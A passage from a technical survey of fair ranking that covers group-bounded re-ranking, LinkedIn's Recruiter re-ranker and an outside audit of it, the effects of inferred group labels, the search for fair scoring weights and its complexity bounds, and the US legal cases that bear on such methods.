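Gorantla and colleagues designed an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It first spreads the original ranking over a longer list with gaps in every block, which restricts how far anyone can fall. It then fills the gaps from the top, moving up the next candidate whose group still needs a place. Once all minimums are met, it moves up anyone whose group is below its maximum. The bounds apply, within a margin, to every run of consecutive places of a chosen length, not just to prefixes. The list therefore stays balanced if the first few candidates drop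 out.

On the COMPAS and German credit data, this algorithm had less underranking than the exact algorithm of Celis and colleagues, at similar representation. FA*IR had similar underranking but usually promoted fewer protected candidates. The gap with the exact algorithm comes partly from rounding. Gorantla and colleagues rounded the exact algorithm's minimums up in every prefix, so a target just above one half reserved the first two places for the protected group. A top scorer from the other group then fell to third, which alone gives an underranking of 3. Their own algorithm had to meet the target only over runs of 100 places.

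They also report that the exact algorithm took 301 seconds for a list of 1,000, while theirs took 1.8 seconds. But this test had only two groups, so the greedy algorithm of Celis and colleagues would have solved the same problem exactly and much faster.

### Combining several rankings

An employer may have several rankings of the same candidates, such as one from each interviewer. Fair rank aggregation looks for a single ranking that meets the group bounds and is as close as possible to all of them. Distance can be measured by Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of candidates in opposite order, or by Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate moves. Changing b, c, d, e, f to b, d, c, f, e reverses two pairs and moves four candidates by one place each, so the Kendall's tau distance is 2 and the footrule distance is 4.

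A simple method replaces each input ranking with the nearest one that meets the bounds, then keeps the replacement with the smallest total distance to the inputs. That total is at most three times the best possible. In the proof, D is the distance between the ideal fair ranking and the input closest to it. Correcting this input moves it by at most D, so the corrected version is at most 2D from the ideal. Its distance to any input is therefore at most 2D more than the ideal's distance to that input. Every input is at least D from the ideal, so the total can at most triple.

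*Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (2025) lowers this factor to just over two for Kendall's tau. In *Fairness in Aggregation*, Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) achieve a factor of two for the footrule. They also find the exact best answer when the user needs only the top k. To do so, they allow the calculation to split a candidate between several places, then prove that a best solution without splits always exists. In tests on seven users' rankings of 268 films and 25 experts' rankings of American football players, their methods for full rankings came within 3% of the best possible total distance. The groups were film genres and football conferences, so the tests are better evidence about the algorithm than about fairness to people.

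The bounds in these results are weaker than those of Celis and colleagues because they apply to only one prefix. A bound on just the first four places would allow the order b, c, d, f, even though the first two are men. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) distinguishes this kind of fairness from a stricter kind that sets bounds at several prefixes. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) sets bounds on successive prefixes of combined rankings that allow ties. Separate bounds for each part of the list could leave a group out of the upper part.

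### What the user has to supply

Celis and colleagues leave the bounds to the user because fairness can mean different things in different settings. The user must then turn a goal such as "equal representation" into a number for every group and prefix, which Parletta and Napoli say is not straightforward. Like FA*IR, the algorithm also requires each candidate's group labels, and a wrong label counts the candidate towards the wrong bound. The algorithm is applied only after scoring, so a bound on the number of women does not correct bias in how women are scored relative to each other.

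The values in W also come from the user, and the algorithm treats them as correct. If the university adds three points to every woman's score, as in the earlier example, the order b, d, c, f is the list sorted by score, so it has no loss. With the original scores, the algorithm reports a 3.2% loss for the same list. A university that distrusts its scores can therefore use bounds to get a list it believes in, but it should not trust the reported loss, which is computed from those scores.

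## LinkedIn's recruiter search, and what wrong group labels do to it

In 2018 LinkedIn put bounds of this kind into Recruiter, a tool that lets employers search its members' profiles. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company re-ranks the search results by gender, and calls the system the first large-scale one of its kind in hiring. The paper's appendix mentions that the genders are inferred, so the bounds apply to guesses about who is a woman.

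### A target for every search

Celis and colleagues left the bounds to the user. LinkedIn takes them from the search itself. The system counts the women and men among everyone who matches the recruiter's criteria, and each gender's share of that pool becomes its target, p. In every prefix of k places, the re-ranked list should satisfy

⌊p · k⌋ ≤ number of group members in the first k places ≤ ⌈p · k⌉

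where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a target of one half, the first two places must include a woman and the first 100 must include 50. FA*IR, before its correction for multiple tests, would accept 40. Geyik and colleagues considered a statistical test harder to explain. They also wanted recruiters to see the same gender mix at the top of the list as in the whole pool.

The rule treats everyone who matches a search as qualified, and gives qualified women and men the same chance of appearing near the top. Any bias in the search criteria therefore biases the target too. If a recruiter searches for a job title that employers rarely give to women, few women will match, and the rule will require few near the top.

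### The greedy algorithm and its variants

DetGreedy, the algorithm LinkedIn deployed, fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that need one. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose all eight applicants match a search, so the target for women is one half. DetGreedy then returns b, d, c, f, the same list as the greedy algorithm of Celis and colleagues. If the university instead set targets by race, at half White, a quarter Asian and a quarter Black, applicants b, c and d would take the first three places based on their scores. Applicant k would take the fourth, because the first four places must include a Black applicant.

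The system covers several attributes at once by treating each combination, such as women in one age band, as a separate group. This quickly produces four or more groups, and DetGreedy can then fail to meet every group's minimum. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two best candidates come from the two small groups, one from each. No minimum applies in the first two places, so those candidates take them. By the third place, both large groups are due their first member, so one of them must miss its minimum.

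With three groups this cannot happen. Two groups could fall due together only if both were already behind their targets, which would put the third group ahead by their combined shortfall. The maximum keeps that lead below one person. The next place adds less than one more to what the two groups are owed, because their targets sum to less than 100%. Together they are therefore owed less than two people, so they can't each be owed a whole person.

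Geyik and colleagues propose two main ways to avoid the problem. The first, DetCons, picks from the group whose minimum will rise soonest when no minimum has to be met immediately. In the four-group example, it gives the first four places to the large groups, so the best candidate comes fifth at the earliest. The second, a relaxed version of DetCons, rounds the positions at which the minimums rise and breaks ties by score.

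DetConstSort can revise its earlier choices. It counts down the list until some group's minimum rises, then puts that group's next candidate in the first empty place. That candidate moves up past lower-scoring candidates until one of them would drop too far to count towards their own group's minimum. If the scores of the two large groups alternate, the best candidate in the example moves up to first place. Geyik and colleagues proved that DetConstSort always meets the minimums, however many groups there are.

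### The simulations and the live test

They compared the algorithms on a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten. Each group had 100 candidates, each list had 100 places, and the scores and target shares were random. With four or more groups, DetGreedy sometimes missed its minimums, and it did so more often as the number of groups grew. The other algorithms never missed one, although only DetConstSort is proven always to meet them. DetGreedy kept the most utility. Because every group drew its scores from the same distribution, the simulations are little help in estimating how much utility re-ranking loses when one group scores lower throughout.

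LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple, kept the most utility and could not fail when gender had only two or three values. In a three-week test in 2018 covering hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, a random half saw re-ranked lists and the other half saw lists sorted by score.

| Result | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for each gender in every prefix | 33% | 95% |
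| Typical share of its target that the less-represented gender reached in the first 100 places | 77% | 99% |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | within 1% of the other half |
| Messages accepted by candidates | – | within 1% of the other half |

Neither difference in messages was statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the system to all Recruiter users.

The improvement in representation was almost automatic, because the algorithm enforces the quantity the test measured, using the same inferred labels. The message counts are more informative, and suggest that recruiters found the re-ranked lists about as useful as the old ones. But the published results don't break the messages down by gender, so they don't show whether women heard from more recruiters.

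### What LinkedIn has said since, and an outside audit

LinkedIn's later statements describe a broader programme. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021) reported that the company's matching algorithms had favoured men, partly because they ranked people by how likely each person was to apply or to reply to a recruiter. LinkedIn built a second AI program to counteract this. In 2022 it added "Diversity Nudges" to Recruiter, which alert a recruiter when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced (Thier, *Corporate America is still too male*, 2022). *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates equal treatment by the algorithm from fair outcomes in the product as a whole. Under this approach, the company explores remedies that need no demographic data and uses such data cautiously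 where it seems justified.

It is less clear whether the 2018 re-ranking still runs. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the search tool without LinkedIn's knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 searches through Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels matched manual labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles.

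Women were under-represented in the first 25 places of nearly every job-specific search. Across all suitable searches, the less-represented gender typically reached about 70% of its target share in the first 25 places and 81% in the first 100. The 81% is closer to the 77% that LinkedIn reported without re-ranking than to the 99% it reported with re-ranking. If women made up 30% of a pool, LinkedIn's rule would guarantee them seven of the first 25 places, or 93% of their target. By the auditors' labels, these lists did not follow the published rule.

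Several things could explain the gap. Recruiter Lite hides people more than three connections away from the searcher, so the auditors may have misjudged some pools. LinkedIn's gender labels may also differ from theirs. Chance explains part of the gap, since in any short list one gender will usually fall somewhat below its target. But in the 12 searches with the most complete data, most of them for technology jobs, women were consistently the less-represented gender. In broader searches for human resources managers and interior designers, men were under-represented near the top.

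Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some form of re-ranking, because the gender gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, because six of their eight cleanest searches returned fewer than 170 people, so the first 100 places held more than half of the pool and were bound to resemble it.

They also repeated searches over five days and found that women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 and first 50 places. A rule that checks each list separately would not detect this.

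### Re-ranking on guessed labels

A single wrong label can undo the correction. Suppose a tool infers gender from first names and labels applicant e, a man, as a woman. That makes five apparent women among the eight applicants, which raises the target for women to 62.5%. DetGreedy still fills the first three places with b, d and c, but it now gives the fourth to e, the highest-scoring remaining applicant labelled a woman. The university interviews the same four people it would have interviewed without re-ranking, but its records show two women instead of one.

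Other mistakes do less damage. If the tool mislabels d as a man, the list becomes b, c, f, d, which still has two women. But d now ranks below f, whom she outscored by three points.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, studied the effect of wrong group labels by running DetConstSort on inferred labels. They used five inference tools: EthCNN, EthniColr and NamePrism, which predict race or ethnicity from names; Genderize, which predicts gender from names; and DeepFace, which predicts race and gender from photographs. They measured the tools' errors on North Carolina voter records and a set of labelled faces. The tools tended to misclassify minority members as White, and DeepFace tended to misclassify women as men.

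They then re-ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes by combinations of race and gender. The people had reported their own gender, and three paid annotators judged each person's race from a photograph. The re-ranking that used these reference labels was the benchmark.

Among the chess players, every set of inferred labels produced a much less representative list than the reference labels did. Re-ranking with the labels from EthCNN and Genderize made the list less representative than it was before. EthCNN had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic. These men filled places meant for Hispanic men, who ended up with a smaller share than in the original list.

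The founders' list was already fairly balanced, but labelling errors still moved individuals a long way. NamePrism mislabelled three high-scoring Black men as White or Asian. This made Black men appear under-represented, so the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men to very high places, which left Black men over-represented. In the equestrian list, inferred labels brought the overall result closer to the benchmark, but most of the tools confused Asian men with White men, which left Asian men under-represented.

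Re-ranking barely changed utility in the three real lists, whether or not it made them more representative, so an operator who monitored only utility would not notice that the labels were failing. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels for fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate.

The evidence against extending LinkedIn's system to race is stronger than the evidence against using it for gender. Judging by the auditors' 95% figure, first names predict a binary gender fairly well. When Behzad and colleagues used EthniColr to sort people into four racial groups, it agreed with human annotators only 65.5% of the time. Merging the groups into White and other raised agreement to 72%. Geyik and colleagues do not report the accuracy of LinkedIn's gender labels.

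### Putting the chance of error into the bounds

Most inference tools give a probability as well as a label, and ordinary re-ranking discards it. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, keep the probabilities and limit the expected number of members of each group. Let P(i, g) be the probability that candidate i belongs to group g. As in the assignment matrix of Celis and colleagues, x(i, j) is 1 if candidate i takes place j and 0 if not. For every group g and every prefix of t places, the ranking must satisfy

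Σ P(i, g) · x(i, j) ≤ U(t, g) · (1 + slack), summed over all candidates i and places j ≤ t

Suppose the tool gives d and f a 90% chance of being women, e a 60% chance, and b and c a 10% chance. The list b, d, c, e then has 2.3 expected men, which breaks a limit of two men in four unless the slack is large enough. The list b, d, c, f has exactly two expected men. The method chooses f over e because f is more likely to be a woman. If the tool simply labels both female, that difference is lost.

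The slack is needed because expected and actual counts differ. If every candidate has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the first two places will go to members of the same group half the time, whatever the order. These differences tend to cancel out in longer lists, so the slack shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the limit. Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that, with high probability, the best ranking under their rule exceeds the original limits only by a margin of this kind. That ranking is also worth at least as much as any ranking that meets somewhat stricter limits. No other method can make the margin shrink much faster. Finding the best ranking exactly is NP-hard, so their algorithm first lets candidates be split between places and then randomly rounds the result to an actual ranking.

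For lists of ordinary length, the guarantee has no practical effect. With a list of 100 places, a limit of 50 per group and a 10% risk of failure, the theorem's formula allows more than 700 members of one group. The theorem shows how errors shrink as lists grow very long. For their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi set a far smaller slack by hand, under 1% for a limit of 50.

The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments. Each experiment ranked 25 of 500 randomly drawn items, aiming for equal numbers from each group. The table gives the best fairness each approach reached under strict limits, on a scale where 1 is perfectly balanced. The standard algorithms, which include DetGreedy, used each item's most likely label. The subset method allows for label errors when choosing the 25 items, but not when ordering them.

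| Data | Standard algorithms | Subset method | Limits on expected counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with more label errors for the minority | at most 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Image search results for occupations | at most 0.77 | at most 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Chess players, by race and gender | 0.61 | at most 0.53 | 0.67 |

In the simulated data, sorting by score alone reached 0.75, so the standard algorithms made the list less fair. The group labels they used were wrong for 40% of the items assigned to the minority and 10% of those assigned to the majority. With the chess players, every algorithm improved on sorting by score. Ghosh and colleagues had found the opposite for one set of labels on the same players, but they used more racial groups and aimed for proportional rather than equal numbers.

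The theory assumes that the probabilities are correct and that errors for different people are independent. The first assumption failed in the chess data, where only 31% of the players given more than a 75% chance of being non-White men actually were. The method still did best, which suggests that it can work with inaccurate probabilities. The second assumption holds when a platform flips some labels at random to protect privacy. It is doubtful when groups are inferred from names, because a tool that misreads one name from a community will probably misread similar ones.

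Ghosh and colleagues had already argued that this kind of method, which allows for uncertainty, is fair only on average over many rankings. They said that might be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's guarantee does apply to a single ranking, but its margin is widest in short lists, such as those used by a recruiter with a few interviews to offer.

### Ranking without labels

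Another approach is to rank without group labels. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) adds random noise to a ranking, so that candidates change places regardless of their group. The paper compares this with DetConstSort and other methods that balance lists of 10 to 100 people by age and sex. It then checks all the lists for balance by housing status, which none of the methods had used. Balancing by age and sex did not guarantee balance by housing status, and the randomised method performed well by comparison when the constraints were noisy. However, randomising doesn't target any particular group, so it isn't guaranteed to correct a known shortage of women. The researchers also needed the housing labels to check whether it had worked.

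In *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) study fairness to the people who receive a ranking, such as job seekers who see a list of vacancies. Their method trains several rankers and chooses among them at random, with probabilities set to keep the quality of results similar for women and men. The rankers don't use the user's gender as an input, but the method needs gender labels to weight the training data, estimate the gaps that determine the probabilities, and test the result.

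The disparities in the paper's title are gaps that cancel out in an overall average. In a simulated job site with 8,000 users and 300 vacancies, the researchers deleted some records of women's interest in managerial jobs and of men's interest in administrative ones. The average quality of results stayed equal for the two groups, but women received worse results for managerial jobs and men for administrative jobs. Finding these gaps required knowing the users' gender. Requiring equality within each job category closed the gaps but lowered the quality of results for both groups.

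A platform could collect labels from a sample of users and keep them out of the live system. Taturyan and colleagues' guarantee requires that sample to represent the whole population, and volunteers may not be representative. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), a LinkedIn paper, about 6% of the company's US members have reported their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn found this sample too small and too self-selected for general use. Statistical corrections recovered the direction of a bias but did not reliably recover its size. The company has instead developed a system that estimates race from surnames, locations and the volunteered data. Behzad and colleagues write that the system combines encrypted probabilities into group totals and then discards the probabilities, so it never assigns anyone a fixed label. It can measure a disparity but can't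 supply the individual labels that DetGreedy needs.

European law also limits what data a platform may hold. Data protection rules specially protect data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be adequate. The provider must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. The duty to delete is easier to meet in an occasional audit than in a re-ranker that needs every candidate's race at every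 search.

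## Changing the scoring weights instead of the result

LinkedIn's re-ranker needs a gender label for every candidate in every search. If users change the scoring formula instead, they need group labels only while choosing the weights, and the same formula then applies to everyone. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first system that helps users find such a formula.

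In their example, an admissions officer gives school grades and SAT scores a weight of 0.5 each and admits the top 500 applicants. The officer expects at least 200 of them to be women, but only 150 are. The system suggests weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the SAT, which meet the target and are still roughly equal.

### The nearest fair weights

The user supplies a set of non-negative weights and a test that accepts or rejects any ranking. The test can set bounds on several groups at once. If the ranking produced by the user's weights fails, the system looks for weights that pass and form the smallest angle with the originals. It measures distance by angle because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, and the angle between the old and new weights is zero.

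Each set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per mark. There are infinitely many such points but only a limited number of rankings, because two candidates can change places only where their scores tie. If p and q are the marks of two candidates, they tie where

w₁(p₁ − q₁) + w₂(p₂ − q₂) + … + w_d(p_d − q_d) = 0

Applicants c and d, for example, have equal grades, but d scored one point higher on the verbal test and two points lower in maths, so d ranks above c when the verbal test counts more than twice as much as maths. With three marks, the weights at which two applicants tie form a plane. These planes divide the space of weights into regions. The ranking is the same throughout each region, so the system has to test only one set of weights in each.

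For the eight applicants, only the plane where d and l tie affects who gets an interview. Applicant l has a 4 in maths and a 1 in everything else. If grades and the verbal test have equal weights, he passes d once maths makes up more than 64% of the total. Apart from exact ties, every possible set of weights selects b, c and e, plus either d or l. The group with l includes a Black applicant but no women.

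Two women can reach the top four only if grades alone count, because grades are the only mark on which f equals e. In that case, c and d have 5 points, b has 4, and e and f have 3 each, so f gets the fourth interview only if she wins the tie.

With two marks, the algorithm starts with all the weight on the first mark and gradually shifts it to the second. It lists every tie between two candidates in the order they will occur, swaps the pair at each tie, and tests the new ranking. It stores the ranges of weights that pass, so it can answer later requests almost instantly. The number of regions grows quickly with more marks, and for three marks it can grow with the fourth power of the number of candidates. Asudeh and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate version, which divides the space of weights into small cells and stores a nearby fair set of weights for each.

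*Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) describes a simpler method that draws random weights within a chosen angle of the user's weights and returns the first set that passes the fairness test. This works well when fair weights are common, but it would almost never find the grades-only solution, because that solution is a single point in the space of weights.

### When no weights meet the target

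Asudeh and colleagues' exact method would not find the grades-only solution either. It skips every pair in which one candidate is at least as good as the other on all marks, so it never checks for a tie between e and f. If the university asked for two women, the system would report that no suitable weights exist.

Liu and colleagues avoid this outcome by looking for the fairest selection available instead of one that meets a fixed bound. They call their measure alpha-fairness. Suppose there are m groups, and group j makes up a share r_j of the selection and q_j of the pool. With their default settings for combining groups, the measure is

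fairness = 1 − √( Σ max(0, |r_j − q_j| − α)² / m )

where the sum runs over the groups. The tolerance α is the largest gap between the two shares that counts as no gap at all. Among the weights that give the highest fairness, the algorithm returns those closest to the user's.

For the eight applicants, with α at zero and women and men as the two groups, the list b, c, d, e has a fairness of 0.75 and b, c, e, l has 0.5. The algorithm would therefore return the university's original weights, which put only one woman in the top four. A university might learn more from being told that no weights work, since this shows that the problem lies in the marks themselves.

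A higher tolerance (α) allows the new weights to stay closer to the old ones. In one test on the XING job profiles, one sex made up 26.4% of the pool and the user's weights were 0.32 and 0.68. With no tolerance, the algorithm changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.55, and that sex got six of 23 places. With α at 0.1, it changed them only to 0.34 and 0.66, and that sex got seven.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed bound on the COMPAS data, considering African-Americans, men and African-American men. No weights met the bound when it was set to perfect fairness. When it was very loose, the search returned a selection with fairness below 0.6. In the fairest selection, the three groups had shares of 30%, 70% and 20%, close to their shares of 34%, 72% and 21% in the pool. The comparison favours alpha-fairness partly by design, because Liu and colleagues evaluated the results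 with the same measure that their algorithm maximised.

### Faster searches

Both methods become slow with many candidates or marks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, their algorithm handled a million simulated records in about 210 seconds, while a version of the earlier method could not handle more than 100,000 in 1,000 seconds.

A 2026 conference paper by Guangya Cai, *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection*, speeds up the search by ignoring the order within the top k. The user sets a minimum and maximum for one protected group and a range for each weight. The algorithm returns any weights within those ranges that meet the bounds, or reports that there are none.

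For small selections, Cai's algorithm moves from one top-k set to another that differs by one person. It updates the count of protected candidates at each step and ignores ties further down the list. With three marks and n candidates, a theoretical version takes time roughly proportional to n times k^1.5. Cai puts the earlier exact method's worst-case time at n⁸.

For large selections, Cai states the task as a set of equations and inequalities. Each candidate c has a variable δ_c, which is 1 if they are selected and 0 if not, and there is a single cut-off score λ. The conditions are:

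- a selected candidate scores at least λ, and a rejected one at most λ
- Σ δ_c = k over all candidates
- L ≤ Σ δ_c ≤ U over the protected group

A commercial solver then looks for weights that satisfy all the constraints. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but it is often fast in practice.

Cai tested the algorithms on COMPAS and on the marks of 384,977 candidates for India's engineering colleges. With two marks, the small-selection algorithm was more than 40 times faster on the Indian data than Cai's improved version of the method by Asudeh and colleagues. With three marks, both new algorithms were more than 3,500 times faster, and with six they were about 100,000 times faster. Cai allowed only tiny changes in the weights in the three-mark and six-mark tests, because the older method could not otherwise finish.

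The tests also show how often fair weights exist near the original ones. Cai drew random weights for selecting 50 people from the COMPAS data and kept 44 sets of weights that failed the fairness bound, which required African-Americans to make up 40% to 60% of the selection. The table combines the success rates with the smallest possible losses, which come from Cai's second paper.

| Largest change allowed in each weight | Fair weights found | Average utility loss |
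|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3 of 44 | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 8 of 44 | 0.35% |
| 0.075 | 18 of 44 | 2.16% |

In most cases, then, small adjustments to the weights were not enough. When the search succeeded, African-Americans typically made up almost 60% of the selection, so the new weights only just met the bound. Re-ranking under the same bounds would have succeeded every time, because the pool contained enough people from both groups.

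### Two ways to measure the change

The second paper, *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026), allows several protected groups and looks for the best fair weights instead of any fair weights. The user can define "best" as either the smallest total change in the weights or the smallest utility loss, as measured by the original formula.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same solution. If the university moves from equal weights to grades alone, the weights change by 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, a total of 4/3. No other set of weights is further from equality. But the only effect on the selection is that f replaces e, which lowers utility by 4.3%. A committee that has to defend its formula in public would probably object to ignoring both tests, however small the loss in utility.

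Minimising the change in weights also tends to produce a fragile formula. The nearest fair weights lie on a tie, so a slight move back towards the original weights makes the selection unfair again. Minimising utility loss avoids this problem. All the weights in a region select the same people and so have the same loss, which lets Cai's algorithm pick a point well inside the region. The grades-only solution has no such interior, because even a tiny weight on either test puts e ahead of f.

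### Ties

Cai treats a set of weights as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets the bounds. The grades-only formula passes by this definition. With one protected group, the algorithm can easily check for such a tie-break. It computes the fewest and the most group members that could be selected from the tied candidates, and compares that range with the bounds.

This is harder with several groups, because a tied candidate may belong to more than one. If every candidate has the same score and each group needs at least one representative, the user has to know whether some set of k candidates covers all the groups. This is a version of set cover, a standard NP-hard problem, and it arises even with only two marks. But Cai's proof requires the number of groups to grow with the size of the pool. With only a few groups, many candidates have the same memberships and are interchangeable,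 so the algorithm only has to decide how many of each type to take. For a fixed number of groups and a small k, this check takes time proportional to the size of the pool.

With three COMPAS groups and a limit of 0.05 on each weight, fair weights existed in seven of 45 cases. With two marks, the search was still up to 50 times faster than the older method when minimising the change in weights, and up to 28 times faster when minimising utility loss.

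### What is known about the difficulty of the problem

Cai also tried to show that no algorithm could be fast in every case. One argument depends on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method takes time proportional to the square of the length of the list. For decades nobody found a method with an exponent below 2, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no such method exists.

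3SUM is linked to fair weights through the geometry problem of deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on one line. Computer scientists already knew that a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast algorithm for 3SUM. Cai's 2025 full version of the first paper shows that a fast search for fair weights would find three such points quickly.

The proof turns each of n points (x, y) into two candidates, with marks (x, y, 1) and (−x, −y, −1), and adds one protected candidate whose marks are all zero, so she always scores zero. Under weights a, b and c, the two candidates in a pair score ax + by + c and −(ax + by + c). One of them therefore scores above zero, unless the point lies on the line ax + by + c = 0, when both score zero. If there are n − 2 places, the protected candidate can have one only if at most n − 3 others score above her, which requires at least three points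 on the same line. Repeating the search on mirrored copies of the points covers lines that would need negative weights.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude that takes time proportional to n^1.9992. Cai's lower bound therefore rests on a false assumption. But the new algorithm does not find fair weights any faster, because the reductions show only that a fast algorithm for fair weights would give a fast one for 3SUM, not the reverse. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that whether three points on a line can be found in less than quadratic time is now an open question. Cai's proof still shows that finding fair weights for three marks in less than quadratic time would answer it.

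In *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, Fischer (2026) re-proves many of the lost geometric bounds under a different assumption, the k-AP hypothesis. If those results cover points on a line, Cai's bound follows from the k-AP hypothesis by the same proof.

Cai's other results need separate treatment:

- **Many marks.** When the number of marks can grow without limit, finding fair weights is NP-hard. The proof doesn't use 3SUM, so it stands. So does the NP-hardness of breaking ties among many groups.
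- **A restricted kind of algorithm.** In a certain decision-tree model, the search takes time proportional to at least n^(d−1) for d marks, where d is three or more. This also stands, but it says little about algorithms outside the model. 3SUM had a quadratic lower bound in a similar model, and the new algorithm got round it by working differently.
- **Small selections with many groups.** If the number of groups grows with the logarithm of the pool, Cai shows that no algorithm can do much better than trying every set of k candidates. This assumes that a problem called orthogonal vectors is hard, along with its extension to more than two sets of vectors.

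The refutation of 3SUM did not affect orthogonal vectors. However, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later refuted the strong exponential time hypothesis, which had been a major reason to believe that orthogonal vectors is hard. This removes support for Cai's assumption but does not show that it is false.

None of this matters much for a university that weights three marks and has only a few groups to consider. The lower bounds describe worst cases, and the one based on 3SUM applies only when k is a fixed fraction of the pool.

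### Ricci v. DeStefano and the case for one rule

Cai prefers a fair formula to re-ranking partly for legal reasons. Re-ranking can apply different standards to different groups, and both papers cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision, as a sign of the legal risk. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* adds that a fair formula avoids disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait), since it does not use group membership once in use.

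The case began when New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit over disparate impact, the unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued. The Court ruled 5–4 that the city had broken Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. An employer may discard results because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had none.

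This supports the claim that changing a result after the scores are known is risky, but it gives much less support to changing the weights instead. New Haven cancelled one test for everyone, without re-ranking anyone or setting different standards for different groups, and it lost because of its reason for cancelling.

The Court considered a change of weights. New Haven counted the written exam as 60% of the score and the oral exam as 40%. According to testimony, weights of 30% and 70% would have allowed the city to consider three Black candidates for the open posts. The majority said that changing the formula could well have violated another part of Title VII, which forbids employers to alter test scores on the basis of race. The same provision covers sex, so an employer that added three points to every woman's score would also risk violating it.

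The majority did say that an employer may consider fairness to all races when it designs a test, before anyone takes it. This timing creates a difficulty for fair formulas. Asudeh and colleagues write that a user who wants to be certain of meeting a target must choose the weights after seeing the data. An employer that did this with its current applicants would come close to what the Court warned against. Asudeh and colleagues also suggest choosing weights on a representative sample and reusing them. That looks more like designing a test in advance, but the selection from later applicants may miss the target.

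A scoring formula can be unfair even when it is applied identically to everyone. Asudeh and colleagues note that American universities once gave extra weight to having a parent who had attended, in order to limit the number of Jewish students.

University admissions come under different laws. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so re-ranking applicants by race would now be very hard to defend. The decision did not settle whether a university may choose race-neutral criteria because of their expected effect on the racial mix of admitted students.

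A federal appeals court had allowed something similar a month earlier, in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. A selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school, partly to increase diversity. The share of offers that went to Asian American pupils fell from 73% to 54%. The court upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. The case supports fair formulas better than *Ricci* does, but still imperfectly, because the school board had not searched for criteria that would produce a set number of pupils from each race. A record of such a search would be strong evidence of a racial purpose.

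The legal risk for employers has since grown. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. That year, the Justice Department also warned organisations that receive federal money against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race or sex, in guidance that does not bind the courts. The president also ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which reduces the danger New Haven feared, although private plaintiffs can still sue.

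For the eight applicants, a fair formula still requires an explicit choice by sex. The grades-only formula gives e and f the same score, so the university reaches its target only by preferring f because she is a woman. If it tossed a coin instead, it would interview two women half the time.

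## Detecting discrimination in a ranking with a causal graph

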